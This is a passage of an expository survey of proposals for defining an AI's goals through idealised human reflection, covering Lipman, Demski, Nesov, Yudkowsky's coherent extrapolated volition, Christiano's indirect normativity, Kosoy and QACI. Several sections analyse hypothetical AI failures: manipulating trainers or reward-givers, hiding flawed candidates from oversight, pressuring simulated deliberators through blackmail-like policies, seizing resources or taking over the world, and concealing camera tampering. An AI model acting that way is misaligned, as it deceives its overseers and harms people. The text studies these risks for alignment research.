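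Lipman looked for a fixed point, a set of options that already includes every way the agent could resolve her uncertainty about those options. Collecting all the finite levels D₀, D₁, D₂, ... is generally not enough, because a procedure that uses a computation from each level in turn, without ever stopping, belongs to none of them. Lipman therefore extended the sequence to transfinite levels, which come after all the finite ones. He proved that a long enough sequence always reaches a fixed point, provided that no single computation can reveal too much. The finite levels are enough if there are limits on the number of steps, on the possible results of each computation and on how many kinds of uncertainty each computation can address.

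The agent doesn't have to go through this sequence as the theorist does. Lipman argued that once the model includes all her options as she sees them, we can only assume that she picks the one that seems best to her. On this view, her rationality can be limited even though she chooses the best procedure she can see.

Lipman's proof shows that a decision can be described completely even when it raises an endless series of questions about how to decide. The proof is less useful for defining preference. It establishes that a fixed point exists without showing how to construct it, and it takes the agent's perceptions as given, however mistaken they are. His model could predict what a confused agent will choose, but an AI that serves her also needs to know when she is confused. The proof also assumes that adding new options never changes how she sees the old ones. Real reflection often does change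 this, as when someone learns what a month on a farm is like and sees her usual dinner differently. Lipman also noted that no procedure can resolve all uncertainty about itself.

### Learning norms at every level

Abram Demski, a researcher in the mathematical theory of agents, tried to work with the regress instead of ending it. Demski's *Learning Normativity* (2020) describes how the problem recurs at each level. Programmers can't write down the right values, so they have a machine learn them. They then have to specify how it should learn, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that this requires assumptions. The machine could learn those assumptions from people too, but only if the programmers specify how. Demski thought each step gains something but leaves a new specification problem.

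Demski used language learning as an analogy. Nobody can state all the rules of English, native speakers make mistakes, and teachers and dictionaries are sometimes wrong. Children still learn to speak correctly, and can end up speaking better than their teachers. No single source defines correct English, but each provides evidence about it. Demski wanted an AI to learn what people *should* do in the same way, treating every kind of feedback as fallible, including feedback about how to interpret feedback.

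An AI can't learn infinitely many levels one at a time, so Demski proposed a single learner that handles them all and shares lessons between them. A preference for simple explanations, for example, is useful at nearly every level. His first attempt used *quantilisers*, which limit how hard a machine optimises. A quantiliser ranks a range of fairly safe plans and picks one at random from the top few per cent. If one of 1,000 plans is disastrous and the machine picks from the top 50, the chance of disaster is at most one in 50, even if the ranking is badly wrong. In Demski's construction, each candidate contains a plan, a way of ranking candidates, a range of safe candidates and a setting for how selective to be. Some candidates supply the parts of a quantiliser that selects new candidates, and the process repeats until the mixture of candidates stops changing.

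That mixture is a fixed point, and Demski warned that there would be "lots of crazy fixed points". Which one the system reaches depends on its initial candidates, just as the result of repeatedly applying F(*p*) = *p*² depends on the initial value of *p*. Harmful initial candidates could select harmless-looking successors with hidden flaws and then disappear, so trainers examining the final mixture would not find the original harmful candidates. Demski's best remedy was to have the system learn directly about the possible fixed points, but, like Lipman, he had no practical way to construct them.

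Demski's follow-up, *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* (2021), explains why adding an overseer isn't enough. If one part of a system judges the rest, nothing judges that part, and it is as likely to contain errors as anything else. Demski wanted hypotheses that judge one another and themselves. The system's trust in a hypothesis could then depend on its existing trust in that same hypothesis, and he did not know how the system should update such beliefs on new evidence.

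One critic doubted that people can give useful feedback at high levels, where they tend to miss what would be obvious in a concrete case. Demski replied that the system only needs to be able to accept such feedback, and can extend lessons from the levels where people do give it. The critic also posed a dilemma about order. If early feedback affects how the AI interprets later feedback, a bad start can lock in a bad outcome. If the order makes no difference, the AI can't improve its interpretation. The dilemma seems too strict, because someone decoding a letter can use the last page to reinterpret the first. But she has to start with some way of reading it, and if that is bad enough, she will misread the last page too.

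The critic preferred a method that works for somewhat more capable systems, with people ready to notice when it fails and replace it. People then don't have to specify all the levels in advance, as long as they can see the failures and still correct them. Demski later focused on what such correction requires. In work from the period covered by *Pointing at Normativity*, his collection of posts on the subject, he argued that trainers must be able to give feedback on any part of a system. For instance, if they can only reward its actions, they can never rule out the hypothesis that it should get rewards by manipulating them. He regarded the ability to give such feedback as necessary for safety but far from sufficient. According to *Abram Demski*, a profile by the research training programme MATS, he now studies when one agent can justifiably trust another. He begins with the simpler but already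 difficult case of an agent trusting itself.

### Nesov changes his mind

By 2011 Nesov had given up the idea that had led him to syntactic preference. He wrote that he had long felt there must be an object called preference that sums up everything people care about, and that one could extract it from them and give it to an AI to optimise. He had since realised that an agent needs more than a preference to make a decision, such as a way of reasoning and a view of which possibilities matter. The agent can judge and replace any of these parts, including its preference. The whole agent could judge even a complete statement of the decision problem.

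In April 2010 Nesov said that a friendly AI requires an exact and complete definition of preference. He later concluded that people can only guess at what they care about and design rules of thumb for finding out. On this view, extracting preference exactly is impossible, and a friendly AI would itself be a rule of thumb, more reliable than people but still subject to moral judgement.

Another user thought this went too far, arguing that a human mind is a computer of finite complexity. With a complete description of itself, it would know what it cares about "up to logical uncertainty", as someone who knows the definition of π knows its digits, apart from the work of computing them. Nesov answered that he was talking about what people can state explicitly. He thought the difficulty was hidden in the phrase "up to logical uncertainty", because one first has to know that following logic leads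 closer to what one wants. He compared it to saying that everyone knows what they should do, up to moral uncertainty.

The critic then asked whether an AI with the single task of proving Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) would be similarly confused. Nesov thought it would, because the task doesn't settle when the AI should risk damaging its hardware, or whether it should adopt a faster way of reasoning that has a tiny chance of being inconsistent. Suppose the new way would let it make 200 good decisions instead of 100, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making them all worthless. The expected number of good decisions is 199.8 with the change and 100 without it, so expected value favours the change, but a rule never to risk inconsistency forbids it. One participant accepted that being logical and being right could conflict in this way.

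The critic is right that a finite mind fixes all the facts about itself, but a description of that mind doesn't yet define what it cares about. A definition of π picks out one number, whereas a complete description of a chess player is consistent with her wanting to win or wanting to lose until someone supplies a normative assumption. Logical deduction can't supply that assumption, because it only derives what the definition already contains. Nesov's argument shows that an agent can question any explicit definition, not that every definition is wrong. For example, a woman who gives animals a weight of 0.6 can question that weight as often as she likes and keep it each time.

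A questioner also asked Nesov how anyone can design rules of thumb without a precise statement of what they approximate. Nesov said that an agent has to use its current rules, knowing they may be wrong. The questioner replied that people are already in this situation, and that the best available AI would then be equivalent to a group of *uploads* (people running as software) improving themselves as well as they could. Nesov largely agreed, but thought algorithms might work out where such a group would end up without running the uploads.

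### What has to stay fixed

Even a group that is free to revise everything needs rules for how it starts and whose revisions count. In a later discussion of Armstrong's proposal, one participant told Wei Dai that people must at some point hand over control to a framework or procedure for reflection specified in advance. Adding another layer of caution only changes which procedure they hand control to. Wei Dai hoped that by then people would understand how to do philosophy well enough for a solution to seem clearly right, much as most people now agree on how to do mathematics and science. If not, he thought, the world would have to coordinate to prevent competition from locking in anyone's values too early.

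Spizzirri (2025), in *The Specification Trap*, objects to any specification that can no longer change in response to what it governs. In one example, designers train an assistant to obtain consent, defined as explicit approval. The assistant later becomes so close to its users that they approve things they would otherwise have refused. Their approval still counts as consent under the old definition, because the designers had no need to distinguish it from free consent when they wrote it. Spizzirri accepts that every mind and government works by some specification, but argues that an autonomous AI's values should keep developing through interaction with people.

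The example is a good reason not to fix a list of rules about consent, but designers still have to fix something, because an AI whose values develop must change them in some particular way, and the assistant's warm relationship with its users is also ongoing interaction. A constitution can allow every clause to be amended, including the amendment procedure itself, but legislators follow the current procedure until they have changed it. Similarly, when a mind revises itself, the part making the change has to keep working during the change. Designers can leave the AI's conclusions and later methods open, but they have to choose the method it uses first.

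## Defining preference by a fixed process of reflection

The best-known proposal for such a first method, which predates Nesov's, is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004). It suggested that a friendly AI should begin by working out what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. The fixed object is then this process, and preference is whatever it yields.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

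Yudkowsky's simplest example is a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. His decision is A, but his *volition*, in Yudkowsky's sense, is B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was. In other cases, supplying one missing fact is not enough. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and gives as his reason that Steve hurts people. An AI that could read Fred's brain might find that he hates Steve and made up the reason, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, his plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky would therefore leave the murder out of Fred's volition.

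Yudkowsky defined the goal for humanity as a whole as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", had become better people by our own standards, and had spent longer maturing together. The last condition stops the AI from extrapolating each person's wishes as if she made all her decisions alone. A later Arbital article, *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, also includes better self-knowledge. For example, someone may want to outlaw green shoes and believe that he wants this out of kindness. If he saw a printout of his emotions, he might find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and change his mind.

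An extrapolation may not give a clear answer. Yudkowsky used *spread* for cases where nobody can predict what a person would want, and *muddle* for cases where she contradicts herself, such as wanting a banana only if she doesn't get one. *Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to her present self. He proposed that the AI act only where many people's volitions agree, and that clear, strong wishes count for more. A muddled preference of 60% of humanity might therefore lose to a firm preference of 10%. The AI should also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. For example, if our distant future selves would probably attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand, the AI should not fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake we have.

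People may dislike the way an AI extrapolates them, so Yudkowsky added that it should extrapolate them as they would wish. The AI would first work out whether Fred wants his hatred to count, and only then what his volition favours. It could even replace the procedure if our volition favoured another. This looks like the regress again, because finding out how we would wish to be extrapolated already requires an extrapolation. Yudkowsky answered that one "cannot bootstrap from a vacuum". Programmers must supply an *initial dynamic*, a first procedure that is precise enough to run and good enough to find a better one. The initial dynamic can contain mistakes, as long as it can still recognise and correct them.

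Yudkowsky left open whether different initial procedures would all lead to the same final one or settle on different ones, each of which approves of itself. He was also still looking for an order of calculation that avoids an infinite recursion. The recursion arises because the AI has to predict what people will come to value, but its decisions will shape the future in which they form those values.

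### Christiano's construction

Yudkowsky expected to teach an intelligent AI how to extrapolate, and did not express "knew more" as a calculation. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2012) tried to state a complete goal in mathematics. *Indirect normativity* is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for defining an AI's goal as whatever a specified process of human reflection would conclude. Christiano did not consider his construction an adequate way to control an AI, but as far as he knew, it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

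The construction starts with high-resolution data D about one person's brain. It defines H as the simplest of all possible programs that explain D. Defining H does not require searching for it, just as defining BB(5) does not require running every Turing machine. H is an input-output map of the person that also covers situations she has never been in.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem does not affect this step. H only has to reproduce what the person would do, mistakes included, so nobody has to separate her reward function from her planner. The normative assumption comes later, in treating what she would eventually conclude as the standard.

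Next, the definition connects H to T, an idealised computer with unlimited speed and memory. A formal description of a programming language such as Python, with no limit on memory, would be enough to specify T. H receives T's display as input and types input back to T. The simulated person can run programs that need any amount of computation, and *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, mentions that she can also make virtual copies of herself. Christiano expected her to begin by building a pleasant place to work and a community to work with, perhaps by simulating worlds like Earth and reconstructing people from them.

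She and her colleagues then deliberate for as long as they like. When they finish, they submit a number between 0 and 1, or a formal definition of such a number. That number is U, and the AI's goal is to maximize it.

An AI can affect a number that a definition has already fixed, as Nesov's agent did in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the deliberators consider the lamp device, agree with the caretaker, and submit a program that contains a copy of the AI. The program works out which strategy the AI follows and returns 1 for "copy", 0.83 for "always 1", 0.17 for "always 0" and 0 for "negate". The AI can prove that U = 1 if it follows "copy" and that U is lower if it follows anything else, so it follows "copy".

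Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* contains a simpler version, also by Christiano. For each possible action *a*, let

U′(*a*) = how good I would judge *a* to be, after an idealised process of reflection.

The AI takes the action with the highest expected U′. The designers then don't have to settle which decision theory is right or which possible worlds the AI should consider, because the person can settle these questions as part of her reflection. Her reflection must be good enough to foresee the effects of each action as well as the AI can, but it need not foresee them any better, because good effects that the AI can't foresee can't influence its choice.

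### Why the AI doesn't have to run the deliberation

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a critical essay on the construction, compares U to the number of primes below N = 2^(2¹⁰⁰). The definition takes one line, but nobody could count that many primes. We still know a good deal about the answer. By the prime number theorem, about one in every ln N numbers below N is prime, and

ln N = 2¹⁰⁰ × ln 2 ≈ 8.8 × 10²⁹.

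An AI could likewise form reasonable beliefs about U without simulating anyone. Suppose it can drain a marsh to build houses or leave the marsh alone. It thinks that the deliberators would rate leaving it at 0.6. It gives a 70% probability to their rating draining at 0.8, and 30% to their rating it at 0.1. The expected score for draining is then

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59,

so the AI leaves the marsh alone. If it could find out their view at a cost of 0.02, it would expect 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 − 0.02 = 0.72, so it would do better to investigate first.

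The calculation of H and T uses nothing that happens in the real world after the scan. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI makes its programmer want whatever is plentiful, but changing the programmer today would not change the result calculated from a model of his earlier brain. *Superintelligence 21* makes a similar point about an owner who calls some of an AI's actions "friendly". An AI whose goal is to hear the word benefits from tricking her into saying it, but if the AI treats the word only as evidence about a hidden standard, tricking her would not help it and would make the evidence less reliable.

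### A starting point for the regress

In 2010 Wei Dai worried that simulated people would have to build an AI to find out what they want, and so on without end. Christiano's simulated people may well build one too, but unlike us, they have unlimited computing power and time, and face no competitor about to release a dangerous AI. Christiano made the proposal because he thought people under threat of catastrophe should spend their effort on avoiding it and leave the philosophy to someone with more time.

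One critic thought this superficial and compared it to building a city on the moon so that its inhabitants could work on global warming. The critic argued that people should try to solve hard problems here and now. But a moon city is expensive, whereas nobody has to build the simulation, because the AI only reasons about its result. The construction still doesn't guarantee that the chain of simulations ends. If the deliberators always pass the question on to another simulation, they never submit a number and U is undefined.

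The deliberators don't have to answer every question either. In Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano considers a machine that does whatever a person would recommend on reflection, and says he would settle for a very good answer instead of the best. People could then ask that machine to design a better successor, which Yudkowsky also hoped his initial dynamic would do.

### Where the deliberation ends

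Christiano's approach lets reflection continue until we would expect it to have settled, which requires no theory of what people value. In the discussion *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart*, one participant preferred his construction to a rival design because it makes weaker assumptions about the nature of morality. But it still assumes that reflection settles, and that it settles on something we should accept. As with the weights for animal pain, a process can have several fixed points or never reach one.

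If there are several possible endpoints, small decisions about the set-up can determine which one the deliberators reach. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* gives the example of hunger. Hungry people are less charitable and think less clearly, which is a reason to leave hunger out of the model, but people who can go hungry may find it easier to sympathise with others who suffer. Someone also has to choose the person to scan, her surroundings, and how long she deliberates. According to the essay, the construction replaces "what is right and wrong?" with "how long do we run the simulation?", even though people have much better intuitions about right and wrong. It concedes that the simulated person's moral views might eventually become stable, which would make the length matter less.

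Another critic argued for the opposite division of labour, in which we work on values ourselves and leave the technical problems to the simulation. The critic's reasons were that we know the pressures we are under better than those on simulated people centuries from now, and that we agree more with our present values than with whatever theirs may become. This makes sense if long reflection is likely to go wrong, but it is less convincing if our present values are confused, as Wei Dai thought his own were.

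### Life inside the simulation

One reader imagined being shut in a box for life to answer a single moral question. He thought that after ten years he might be resentful or mentally ill, and might give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that someone with unlimited computing power can make herself very comfortable and need not be alone.

With that freedom, the person might design an attractive companion, spend more and more of her time on pleasure, and never get round to the question. Her early choices about her surroundings would influence every later choice, so two nearly identical starting points could lead to very different outcomes. She would also start alone, so she would have to create any colleagues, organise their society and prevent value drift in everyone, including herself. One critic considered this far too hard for one person. Christiano's proposal gives her as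 much time as she needs, but her values can drift during that time.

She can also make technical mistakes. If she starts a program that never finishes, T never responds again. The designers could have T stop any program after a million years, but Christiano wanted her to be able to run computations of any length. Another participant suggested keeping the limit and giving T an instruction that reports at once whether a program will ever stop. No real computer can have such an instruction, but T could because it exists only as a definition. This change would make U somewhat harder for the AI to reason about.

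The person will probably realise that she is hypothetical, since no real person has an infinitely fast computer. Christiano admitted that this discovery would change his own views on how much hypothetical people matter. If human values are partly selfish, she and her colleagues might direct the AI to serve themselves and neglect people in the real world. A designer could pick an unusually altruistic person, but would then be choosing the values in advance.

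### When the deliberators think about the AI

The AI may be able to influence the deliberators if they reason about it, even though it can't send them a message. Before they submit a goal, they may want to predict what the AI would do with it, and they could use T to run the AI's program and find out. What they see depends on how the AI decides, just as the contents of the second box in Newcomb's problem depend on the player's decision. Wei Dai worried that the AI would use this to make them choose a goal that is easy to maximise. For example, it might adopt a policy of cooperating only if they submit a program that always returns 1. He briefly considered this a strong argument against indirect normativity in general.

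Nesov replied that the deliberators should not run the AI, or any other dangerous program, on T until they know how to do it safely. Nesov also said that the AI is supposed to influence the value of U but must not influence the people who write U's definition. Wei Dai accepted the point about safety, but read Christiano as treating this restriction as a precaution that the deliberators might drop once they understood enough theory. They might then partly simulate the AI to see what it would do with different goals.

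*An argument against indirect normativity* raised a related objection based on blackmail. The post omitted the details because LessWrong banned discussion of such threats at the time, but reported that Christiano considered the objection serious. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that AIs with other kinds of goals are vulnerable to blackmail too. Another commenter pointed out that the simulated researchers could notice any danger we can notice, and refuse to bargain until they are ready. This helps only if the researchers notice the danger before they first simulate someone who can threaten them.

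### Harm done before the AI knows its goal

An AI with Christiano's goal initially knows very little about which outcomes score highly under U. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more computers and energy, so the AI may begin by collecting them, and people could die before it learns that their deaths lower U. Nesov called such a system an *eventually-friendly* AI. If it found no shortcut to predicting the deliberators, it might use up the universe's resources on the calculation and never produce anything of value.

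Wei Dai was less worried about this. He argued that an AI clever enough to see that taking over the world would raise U should also see that it should do so without destroying anything valuable. He thought it more likely that the AI, with a realistic amount of computing power, would make no progress with the definition and do nothing.

Christiano's defence was that people can already predict some things about U. Nobody knows exactly what the deliberators would conclude, but we can be fairly sure they would not favour torture. If the AI can do any reasoning that we can, it will reach the same conclusion.

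### The hash argument

Wei Dai answered with a thought experiment in which the designers replace the brain data D in the definition with its *cryptographic hash*. This is a short string that a computer can easily calculate from a file, but from which nobody can feasibly recover the file. The new definition specifies a search through all possible files for the one with this hash, then continues as before. If the hash is long enough that no other file in the search shares it, the new definition picks out the same H and U.

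We can still say that U probably counts torture as bad because we know that the hash came from a human brain, but an AI that has only the definition can't. To recover even 300 unknown bits of the file by trial and error, it would have to try up to 2³⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁹⁰ possibilities, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. So we can't assume that an AI can work out everything about U that we can. The original definition contains D itself, but Wei Dai doubted that even then an AI with modest computing power could turn raw brain data into a usable model of a person.

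Christiano replied that the AI doesn't have to work from the definition alone, because it can notice that people are good at predicting one another and copy their methods or ask them. Wei Dai asked what question the AI would put to them, since nobody can define "torture" formally enough to connect the answer to U. This objection was stronger in 2012 than it is now, because today's language models learn from human writing and can predict many of the answers people would give before anyone gives the models a formal goal. The AI would therefore not have to build its model of people from a brain scan, but it would still have to recognise that a long formula about programs and data refers to one of those people.

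The argument therefore shows that two definitions of the same number can differ greatly in how useful they are to an AI, not that U is the wrong goal.

### Whether a self-contained definition is enough

Nesov doubted Christiano's number more generally, because he expected that no one could write a self-contained description of the world or of human value. He thought the solution had to include the process of making observations. He also saw no reason to think a single real number could express everything that matters when comparing possible futures. Another reader worried that U would become obsolete once people had changed themselves beyond anything in the original scan.

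Christiano replied to the other reader that H only starts the process. The deliberators can simulate the kinds of minds people might later become and take their views into account. They can also submit a rule that depends on what the AI will observe, so a fixed definition can allow for new information. But the deliberators would have to foresee which observations matter in a world they know only through simulations. If their simulations leave out something important about the real future, later observations can correct the rule only if the deliberators have allowed for that.

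### Delegating to future selves

Christiano later gave two reasons for replacing his 2012 definition. An AI could be able to acquire power without being able to reason about a definition so abstract. The hypothetical people in it would also live in such strange conditions that they might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones from real people.

Christiano's newer version appears in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which he founded. The report's main example is an AI that predicts what security cameras will show. Some plans would produce reassuring pictures only because someone has tampered with the cameras. The AI may know about the tampering, and the research problem is to get it to report what it knows. Christiano wanted a definition of utility that relies only on the kind of question such an AI could answer.

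In this version, a woman today picks someone to judge on her behalf, for example herself a little later, in a future where the AI has kept her safe. That person picks the next judge, and so on. Each judge only has to recognise a slightly wiser version of herself, but after many steps the judges may understand consequences the woman can't grasp today. The AI then prefers futures that the later judges rate highly. To use this definition, the AI has to predict people in realistic conditions, and predict futures it would need to understand anyway to gain influence.

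Wei Dai pointed out that the chain may lead to someone in a very unlikely future, and that a power-seeking AI has no need to predict such people well. He also asked how the AI would get an opinion from a judge who is busy with her own life. One could copy her into a virtual room and explain the original woman's situation, but the copy would then know she is hypothetical.

Christiano wanted each judge to evaluate only her own future, as if she were instructing her own AI, but he doubted that the strong form of this idea could work. Suppose a late judge realises that her AI did something terrible early on. If she reports it, the AI will choose a different course and she will never exist, so she may prefer to say that all is well. Christiano thought that other ways of defining values also have this problem, often more severely, and that some avoid it only by being vague.

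He has also been sceptical of giving an AI any such abstract goal, and called it at best a plan B if methods with more direct feedback fail. In the discussion *How is ARC planning to use ELK*, one contributor wrote that people should decide when and how AI takes part in moral deliberation, and that every proposal they had seen for AI to replace that deliberation seemed really bad.

### Kosoy's alternative

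Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, proposed that an AI could infer a person's values without asking the person to state them or simulating centuries of deliberation. The AI would take a description of the person as a program and look for the utility function U for which it is most reasonable, in a formal sense, to call that program an intelligent agent with utility function U.

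"Most reasonable" must then serve as a normative assumption, because Armstrong and Mindermann showed that many utility functions fit the same behaviour about equally simply. Kosoy expected that all natural ways of making the phrase precise would give similar results, but nobody had yet worked out the mathematics. She drew a comparison with formal theories of prediction, where the choice of programming language affects the details but seldom the main conclusions.

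Kosoy also thought that building an AI for a given utility function is feasible only if its trainers can generate examples with known scores. Her AI would practise on artificial agents whose goals the trainers had chosen, then apply what it had learned to people. Christiano objected that these agents would have to be as sophisticated as real people, and that anyone who could build them could already build a powerful AI and would need a solution before then. Kosoy replied that the agents need only be as complex as the AI's model of people. Christiano thought that this was still too demanding, because an AI can recognise that people solve Sudoku puzzles without being able to solve them as people do, so it could tell simple artificial agents from people.

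In a later version called PreDCA, the AI also works out mathematically who its user is. Tamsin Leake, of the research group Orthogonal, found it hard to predict whether the mathematics would pick out the part of the user's mind that we want an AI to serve.

### Questions, answers and counterfactuals

Leake's alternative, the *question-answer counterfactual interval* (QACI), again relies on deliberation. A user receives a file with a question, works for a fixed interval, such as a week, and saves an answer in another file. The AI's goal refers to these two files. The AI has to locate them in a mathematical model of the world and determine what the answer would have been if the first file had held a different question.

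Each answer can become part of the next question, so a chain of 5,200 one-week intervals gives a century of deliberation. The user starts every week from the same real situation, with notes from the previous week, so nobody has to live through the whole century. The chain can still drift, because a mistake in one week's notes passes to the next.

Leake and Persson wrote the plan out as mathematics in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, and Leake explained and defended it in *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*, a conversation between characters from an anime series. *the QACI alignment plan table of contents* lists further work, including posts that treat QACI as a way to implement coherent extrapolated volition. Most of the difficulties concern the files. Like the hash of a brain scan, they identify a person without describing her, so the AI's model must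 represent our world precisely enough for the AI to distinguish the right files from similar ones elsewhere. Leake also had not settled which formal language to use for the goal and the user's answers.

QACI, Kosoy's proposal and Christiano's definitions have made it much clearer what a fixed process would have to specify, but an engineer could not build an AI from any of them today.

### Should we follow our idealised selves?

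Even if an AI could predict the deliberators' conclusions perfectly, someone might ask why those conclusions should bind her. Philosophers debated this question before it came up in AI. In the 1980s Peter Railton proposed that what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of her would want her actual self to want, so that the informed self acts as an ideal adviser.

David Sobel objected in 1994 that such an adviser would have to know what very different lives are like from the inside. An Amish farmer's experience, for example, may depend partly on his never having seriously considered another way of living. Someone who remembers a hundred other lives can't experience his life as he does. The adviser could live each life in turn, forget it, and recover all the memories at the end, but Sobel doubted this would produce one reliable point of view. He also suggested that the adviser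 might see our lives as we would see life after a severe brain injury, and conclude that we would be better off dead.

Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that fully informing a person would change who they are. A shy woman who has vividly experienced many bold lives may no longer be shy, and people with different personalities respond differently to the same facts. If her fully informed self has become a different kind of person, the shy woman needs some further reason to accept that self's advice.

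Christiano's deliberators don't need full information, but they could change just as much over centuries with unlimited computing power. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with tiny mirrored machines that perform some computation, which is probably not conscious. He can only describe its appeal as a bit like happiness and a bit like abstract jazz. The present Joe would rather create a world of happy puppies, which galaxy Joe calls a terrible mistake. In the thought experiment, Joe would agree if he went through the same process, but that doesn't tell him whether the process revealed something precious or turned him into an alien.

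Smaller changes raise the same problem. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or logical errors, but turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns this has to decide whether her ideal self should read it. The novel's effect looks like brainwashing to her before she reads it and will look like insight afterwards.

Carlsmith considers three ways to choose the right process. The first is to pick one without reference to the person's attitudes, and the most natural candidate is full information. This works well for a man who mistakes petrol for gin, because he already knows what he wants to drink, but less well for someone with conflicting values, because the facts don't determine which value she should prioritise. The second is to follow her actual views about how to reflect, but those may be as mistaken as her other views. The third is to follow the views she would have after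 ideal reflection, but finding those views requires already knowing the ideal process. Yudkowsky's clause about extrapolating people as they would wish raises the same choice between actual and idealised wishes.

Carlsmith concludes that people can choose how much authority to give their hypothetical selves, but don't have to give them any. Yudkowsky's rule about distance is one such choice. An AI following it would refuse to build galaxy Joe's machines, since nobody can explain to the present Joe why they are good. But it might take the warning about the puppies seriously, though Joe may still prefer the puppies.
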